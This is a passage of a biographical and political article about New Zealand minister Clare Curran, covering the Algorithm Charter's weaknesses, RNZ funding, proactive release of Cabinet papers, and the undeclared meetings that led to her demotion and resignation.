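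The same review also identified many of the Charter's weaknesses. Many agencies did not know what counted as an algorithm. Some worried that a self-assessed risk rating was too easy to "game", and a few thought another agency had underestimated the risk of an important algorithm. No body was responsible for giving advice or checking compliance. One sophisticated user of algorithms had declined to sign because it feared it could not afford to comply, so the voluntary Charter did not cover an agency that particularly needed it. Taylor Fry suggested an oversight body and a public register updated every year. The Charter's voluntary status was outside the review's terms of reference, but Taylor Fry still warned that light regulation limited how much assurance the Charter could offer the public.

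Canada's federal government had chosen a stricter model. Its directive on automated decisions is compulsory and sorts systems into four levels of impact. The lowest level needs no expert peer review, the middle two need at least one reviewer and the highest needs two. Agencies must publish their impact assessments before using a system.

Bocacao complicates the complaint that New Zealand's promises are unenforceable. Much of what the Charter asks for is already law: the Official Information Act gives people a right to reasons, the Human Rights Act prohibits discrimination, and the Ombudsman can investigate. On this view, agencies mainly need clear instructions for meeting their existing duties. The argument is persuasive about individual decisions, but these rights are of little use to people who don't know that an algorithm was involved or that they can complain.

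### The Charter in 2025 and 2026

The thesis has a companion white paper, Bocacao, Knott and Lensen (2026), in *Re-Engineering NZ Govt Guidance for Trustworthy AI*; Knott is the Alistair Knott who helped found the Otago centre. One section, *The Algorithm Charter has yet to develop into the world-class framework*, sorts the suggestions from the 2021 review into seven groups and tracks them to January 2025. The government had completed two:

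- a more detailed way of assessing risk
- a network in which agencies share their experience.

Two more had moved forward, mainly through work outside the agencies leading the policy. An independent Māori organisation had developed a model for governing AI, and the Ministry of Social Development had written technical guidance that other agencies could use for older kinds of machine learning. There was no public evidence of progress on the remaining three: the oversight body, the register and new ways of involving citizens. Work on them could have continued out of public view, although a register that the public could not see would serve little purpose.

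The main improvement is the risk assessment. Stats NZ's *Algorithm impact assessment user guide* is part of a toolkit, released in December 2023, that takes agencies through questions on privacy, unfair outcomes, safety and human oversight. In a preliminary test, agencies check whether an automated decision would have a material impact on people, which clears up much of the confusion about what the Charter covers. Two years later, no agency had published a completed assessment.

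In December 2025, Bocacao searched every signatory's website for the word "algorithm" and found only one agency-wide list, the Ministry of Justice's. Such a search can miss documents, and the police had released a stocktake by 2021, but a member of the public would probably not find much more.

The government's list of signatories has grown to 29, and Inland Revenue's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* still describes how the department applies the commitments. But as of March 2026, the agencies that had not signed included Health New Zealand, which runs the public hospitals, and the Customs Service, which screens everyone who crosses the border. The government's separate guidance on generative AI overlaps with the Charter, so officials at signatory agencies may have to reconcile the two themselves.

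The Charter requires little of signatories in their wider use of AI and does not oblige them to have an AI policy. Pennington (2026) reported in *MBIE abandons AI policy in same month AI expansion recommended* that MBIE, a signatory, abandoned work on its own AI policy in March 2026, the month it received advice to expand AI "across all common processes". Staff had raised concerns about governance, risk assessments and Māori data sovereignty, and the ministry did not tell them it had dropped the policy.

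The central record that officials told Curran was missing in May 2018 still does not exist. The New Zealand Government's *Artificial Intelligence in the New Zealand Public Service Work Programme to 2027* includes a shared hub for agencies' AI registries, but it is uncertain whether the hub will list simpler tools. Bocacao argues that the rules should cover these tools because conventional automation can do as much harm as AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme, one of the best-known failures of automated government, did not use AI.

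## The undeclared meetings and the end of her time as minister

Apart from digital services, Curran had two large projects as a minister. She wanted to turn Radio New Zealand (RNZ), the state-funded broadcaster, into a wider public media service with its own television channel. She also wanted the government to publish official information without waiting for a request, a practice known as proactive release. In her NetHui speech, she listed both among the priorities for her first 100 days. Her standing on both suffered when she omitted two meetings, one with an RNZ executive, from answers to Parliament.

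### Public media

The planned service, RNZ+, would have no advertising and would include a free-to-air television channel. Before the election, Labour had promised $38 million a year for RNZ and NZ On Air, the agency that funds local programmes. The May 2018 Budget provided $15 million, and Peacock (2018), in *Budget 2018*, reported that nobody yet knew how the government would divide the money. Curran said more would follow in later Budgets.

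She left the division to a four-member advisory group, which Cabinet had set up in February to investigate a permanent Public Media Funding Commission. According to Scoop's *Public media advisory group established*, the commission would be a non-political body advising Parliament on what public media needed. In July Curran announced the split:

- $6 million for a joint fund to make programmes for audiences such as Māori, Pacific peoples and children
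- $4.5 million for RNZ
- $4 million for NZ On Air
- $500,000 for research into future funding.

The group's chair, Michael Stiassny, told RNZ (2018) that there was no support for a fully funded RNZ television station. He thought protecting the Māori language was more urgent. Curran replied that "the plan has not changed" and that one Budget could not pay for everything. RNZ's chief executive, Paul Thompson, compared the extra money to a "dose of steroids" but said he would deal with television if and when it happened. Curran had secured about 40 per cent of the promised annual sum and still planned a channel that her advisers did not think feasible in the short term. Neither the channel nor the commission existed when she resigned two months later.

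### Proactive release

Proactive release got much further. Under the Cabinet Manual, the guide to how ministers should conduct government business, ministers were already expected to publish papers on significant policy decisions, but in practice each minister chose what to release. In the week of Curran's NetHui speech, officials at the State Services Commission proposed normally publishing Cabinet papers and the main advice behind them within six weeks of a decision. They wanted to start in February 2018 and cover everything since the government took office.

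The officials sent this proposal to Chris Hipkins, the Minister of State Services, and Curran, as his associate minister, led the work from December. Her briefings, published in the State Services Commission's *Proactive Release of Official Information* (2018), show that the plan became narrower as other departments commented on it. The Treasury warned that ministers might start raising matters orally to avoid a written record, and that officials might stop writing down frank advice. By April 2018, publishing the advice was optional and the policy no longer applied back to 2017. The planned start moved from March to July and then to October.

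The proposal was due before a Cabinet committee on 20 August, four days before Curran lost responsibility for open government. Hipkins took the final version to Cabinet in September. Hipkins (2018), in *Government to proactively release Cabinet papers*, announced that ministers would publish papers lodged from 1 January 2019 onwards, within 30 business days of a decision, unless they had a good reason not to. The six-week deadline was unchanged, although two departments had asked for twice as long. Hipkins did not mention Curran. The State Services Commission's *Cabinet Paper Strengthening Proactive Release Requirements* (2018) put the cost of releasing Cabinet material at only about $384,000 a year across government.

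This is probably Curran's most lasting achievement in office, though she shares the credit with the officials who proposed it and the minister who finished it. The Public Service Commission's *The Next Steps in the Public Release of Official Information* later reported that more Cabinet material was available to the public than ever before. But ministers still decide what counts as a good reason to withhold a paper, and the policy does not have the force of law.

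### Breakfast with Carol Hirschfeld

In early November 2017, Curran began texting Carol Hirschfeld, RNZ's head of content, to arrange a meeting. They had breakfast on 5 December at the Astoria, a busy Wellington café, and discussed the state of the media and RNZ's part in it. Two days later, Curran left the breakfast off a list of meetings she gave in reply to a written parliamentary question. Melissa Lee, a National MP, had been asking about Curran's contact with RNZ. Curran eventually corrected the answer and said she had not thought of the breakfast as an official meeting.

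That explanation is weak because Curran was the minister responsible for RNZ's funding, was planning its expansion, and had spent a month arranging to discuss the broadcaster with one of its senior executives.

The omission became a much bigger problem on 1 March 2018, when Thompson and RNZ's chair, Richard Griffin, told a select committee (MPs who examine the work of public bodies) that the two women had met by chance. *Statement from RNZ Chair Richard Griffin & Chief Executive Paul Thompson* says Hirschfeld had repeatedly assured Thompson of this. On 25 March she told him that the meeting had been prearranged, and she resigned two days later.

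Accounts differ on whether Curran also claimed the meeting was a coincidence. A later timeline in the Otago Daily Times says both women did. But on the day Hirschfeld resigned, the paper's *Curran admits mistake over RNZ meeting* reported Curran saying that her office had contacted RNZ after the hearing to say the meeting was planned. RNZ attributed the false account only to Hirschfeld in its statement, so the timeline is probably wrong on this point.

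Curran can still be criticised for leaving others to correct the false account of her meeting that a parliamentary committee had been given. She knew about it for more than three weeks. She told RNZ (2018) that her office had contacted the broadcaster twice and that "it then became a matter for RNZ to deal with". She denied suggesting that Griffin should stay away from the committee.

Griffin and Thompson returned on 5 April to apologise. In Newshub's *'Embarrassed, disillusioned'* (2018), Griffin complained that an attempt to cover up "a prosaic meeting at a Wellington cafe" had led to RNZ losing a senior member of staff. He said the problem was the deception, not the meeting. The prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, kept Curran in her job, saying Curran had corrected her answer but should not have taken two and a half months to do so.

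### The search for a Chief Technology Officer

According to Ardern, Curran corrected the record in late February 2018. Around the same time, Curran held her second undeclared meeting.

The meeting concerned the post of Chief Technology Officer, which Curran had promised at NetHui. The officer would advise ministers on technology and challenge their thinking. Rod Drury, founder of the accounting software company Xero, had first suggested the idea. The government created the post on 19 December 2017 and took applications until mid-January.

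More than 60 people applied. Ministers' messages, summarised in Newshub's *Revealed* (2018), show that Curran told Ardern about a shortlist of four on 28 January but worried that "they've left at least one person off the list". On 8 February she said there was a preferred candidate. Four days later she announced that she would not appoint anyone and would widen the search. She said publicly that she was not confident they had found the right person.

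Derek Handley, a New Zealand entrepreneur living in New York, contacted her about the job on Twitter the next day. They arranged a meeting through her personal Gmail account and met alone at 8pm in her office in the Beehive, the building where ministers work. She did not put the meeting in her diary or tell her staff or officials. Newstalk ZB dates it to 22 February, but it almost certainly took place on 27 February, the date given by Newshub, the NZ Herald and the Otago Daily Times. According to Newshub, the pair were still exchanging messages on the 26th to agree on a time.

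Curran told Handley to register his interest with officials at MBIE, as she had told others who approached her, and in March she texted him the address. Applications reopened on 8 May. Handley applied in June, then went through interviews and tests. When Curran told Ardern in early July that he was one of four finalists, Ardern replied that she was "happy to leave the process to you and the team". On 31 July Curran told Ardern she was recommending Handley, and on 8 August he learned he had the job.

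On 16 August, Handley wrote to Curran that they should settle any conflicts of interest and the contract before announcing his appointment, according to 1News' *Released* (2018). His gut feeling was that the announcement "risks being rushed and not fully thought out". Curran assured him that they were working through the issues quickly.

### Removal from Cabinet

On Monday 20 August, Curran's office realised that she had met Handley in February. Ardern said it came up while they were working out when Curran first had contact with one of the candidates. Curran had also left the meeting out of an answer to a written parliamentary question. Jones (2018), in *Clare Curran sacked from Cabinet, PM Jacinda Ardern announces*, dates the answer to March, while Ardern called the question recent in her statement. Ardern learned of the problem that Monday. 1News' *Government reveals details of emails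 between Clare Curran and Derek Handley* (2018) reported that on Tuesday Curran was still emailing Handley about the issues on his future work plan, with background documents attached.

Ardern announced on Friday 24 August that she was removing Curran from Cabinet. Curran offered to give up her Government Digital Services and open government portfolios, and Ardern accepted. Megan Woods took over digital services, including the AI action plan and the unfinished algorithm review, and Hipkins took back open government. Curran remained a minister outside Cabinet, as Minister of Broadcasting, Communications and Digital Media and Associate Minister for ACC.

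In her statement, which Scoop published as *Clare Curran removed from Cabinet*, Ardern said Curran had not recorded the meeting, told her staff or officials about it, or answered Parliament accurately. Ardern accepted that Curran had not meant to hide the meeting but said this was her second misjudgement. She added that transparency mattered even more because Curran was responsible for open government. Curran apologised and said she took "full responsibility for not following proper process".

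David Seymour, leader of the small opposition party ACT, called the penalty a "slap on the wrist with a wet bus ticket". He said Ardern should have dismissed a minister who had been dishonest with her, the public and Parliament. Ardern replied in RNZ's *PM* (2018) that some people would think it harsh to sack someone from Cabinet "for not writing something in a calendar". This made the offence sound smaller than her own statement had. Curran had now given Parliament two inaccurate written answers within a year, while a missing diary entry could more easily be carelessness.

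A better argument for the penalty Ardern chose is that nobody had shown that Curran lied, and that she lost the two roles most closely connected with the mistake. Leaving her in charge of broadcasting is harder to defend, since her first omission had concerned RNZ.

On 24 August, Ardern described Handley as a candidate in the final stages of the appointment process, although he had known for more than two weeks that he had been chosen. Hipkins asked the State Services Commission to check that the meeting had not affected the outcome.

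### The Gmail questions and resignation

Parliament was in recess when Ardern announced the demotion. When it returned, National focused on the email account. On 5 September Lee asked Curran what government business she had conducted through Gmail. Curran stumbled through her reply. She said she had used the account "from time to time" and had followed her obligations as a minister in doing so, according to the NZ Herald. She also assured MPs that her staff had access to her email accounts.

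New Zealand had no strict rule against ministers using personal email, but they were expected to pass anything official to their staff so that there was a record. Curran's assurance about access did not resolve the main concern, the lack of a record, because her staff had not known about the Handley meeting until August, whatever access they had to the account.

Curran took leave the next day, and Woods answered for her. Woods had so little information that she asked Lee to put her questions in writing. That evening Curran told Ardern she would resign, and she announced it on 7 September. Kris Faafoi took over broadcasting and Peeni Henare became Associate Minister for ACC.

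In a prepared statement quoted in RNZ's *Clare Curran* (2018), Curran said her mistakes "weren't deliberate or undermining the political system" and that others had greatly amplified them. She said the pressure had become intolerable. She also said she rarely used Gmail for work, that people could have obtained the emails, and that she had not used the account to conceal anything. She took no questions. Ardern said the decision was Curran's alone and that she agreed with it.

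National's leader, Simon Bridges, said the public deserved to know what other government business Curran had conducted by personal email. The emails released that month do not show a plan to hide the meeting, and they support her claim that she sent Handley to officials to apply. But her point that people could have obtained the emails is of limited value, because a minister's office has to know what to look for when it answers an official information request, and hers did not know the meeting had taken place.

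### The offer withdrawn

The Commission's check cleared the appointment process. Newshub reported that the Commission's chief legal officer found that the recruitment had been suitably robust, that the February meeting had not prejudiced it, and that a fully informed observer would not reasonably suspect Curran of bias. A legal challenge was therefore unlikely to succeed. The timing supported these findings, since the meeting took place after the first round had failed and more than two months before the second began.

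The check dealt with whether the process was fair and lawful, a narrower issue than whether Curran should have met a prospective candidate alone and off the record. Woods later defended Ardern against claims that she had been closely involved, saying Curran had "acted independently in deciding who the preferred candidates were". That cleared the prime minister but made Curran's private contact with Handley look more important.

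Handley learned on 12 September that the government was rethinking the post. Two days later, Woods (2018) announced in *Government rethinks CTO role* that she had stopped the process. She said the decision did not reflect on Handley, and that the job overlapped with other portfolios and with the Government Chief Digital Officer's role. Those overlaps existed when Curran created the post, so they do not explain why the government noticed them only after offering someone the job.

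Another possible reason is that many people in the technology industry had objected to Handley. The Spinoff's *Derek Handley appointment as CTO 'terminated' after Curran controversy* (2018) described heavy criticism when his name became public in August. Handley acknowledged that he was "not steeped in the local IT community" but argued that his work with start-ups and large companies suited a role about the country's future.

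The government paid Handley $107,500, made up of $100,000 for three months of a one-year contract and $7,500 for set-up costs. National's Nick Smith, in *Handley pay out appalling* (2018), called the appointment "a shambles from the beginning" and demanded the "hidden emails". Handley said he would give the money to a fund for people who lacked digital skills or access.

Smith spent two weeks trying to obtain the Gmail correspondence through Parliament. Hipkins suggested that Smith file an official information request, but the Speaker, Trevor Mallard, then ordered Hipkins to have the emails ready. Mallard had answered questions about Curran's contract at the Ministry for the Environment 11 years earlier, when he was a Labour minister.

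Handley released his own messages on 25 September. He said they showed nothing inappropriate and that he had spoken up because the government's silence had "fuelled speculation", according to RNZ's *Derek Handley releases correspondence with Jacinda Ardern and Clare Curran* (2018). The messages were more awkward for Ardern than for Curran. In April Handley had texted Ardern that people were urging him to consider "this CTO thing". Ardern said she had not engaged with him after he mentioned the job. She had not discussed it with him, but 1News reported that she replied with her email address, which he had also asked for.

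The government published a fuller set of documents two days later. In December Woods scrapped the CTO post in favour of "a small group of people" to advise on digital policy. Smellie, in *Govt scraps CTO role in favour of 'a small group'*, reported that she had concluded all the necessary skills would be hard to find in one person. Curran had warned of much the same thing in February, after turning down the first applicants.

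Curran returned to the back benches as the MP for Dunedin South. Leaving Parliament at once would have forced a by-election. In August 2019 she announced that she would retire, and she left Parliament at the 2020 election after 12 years as an MP.
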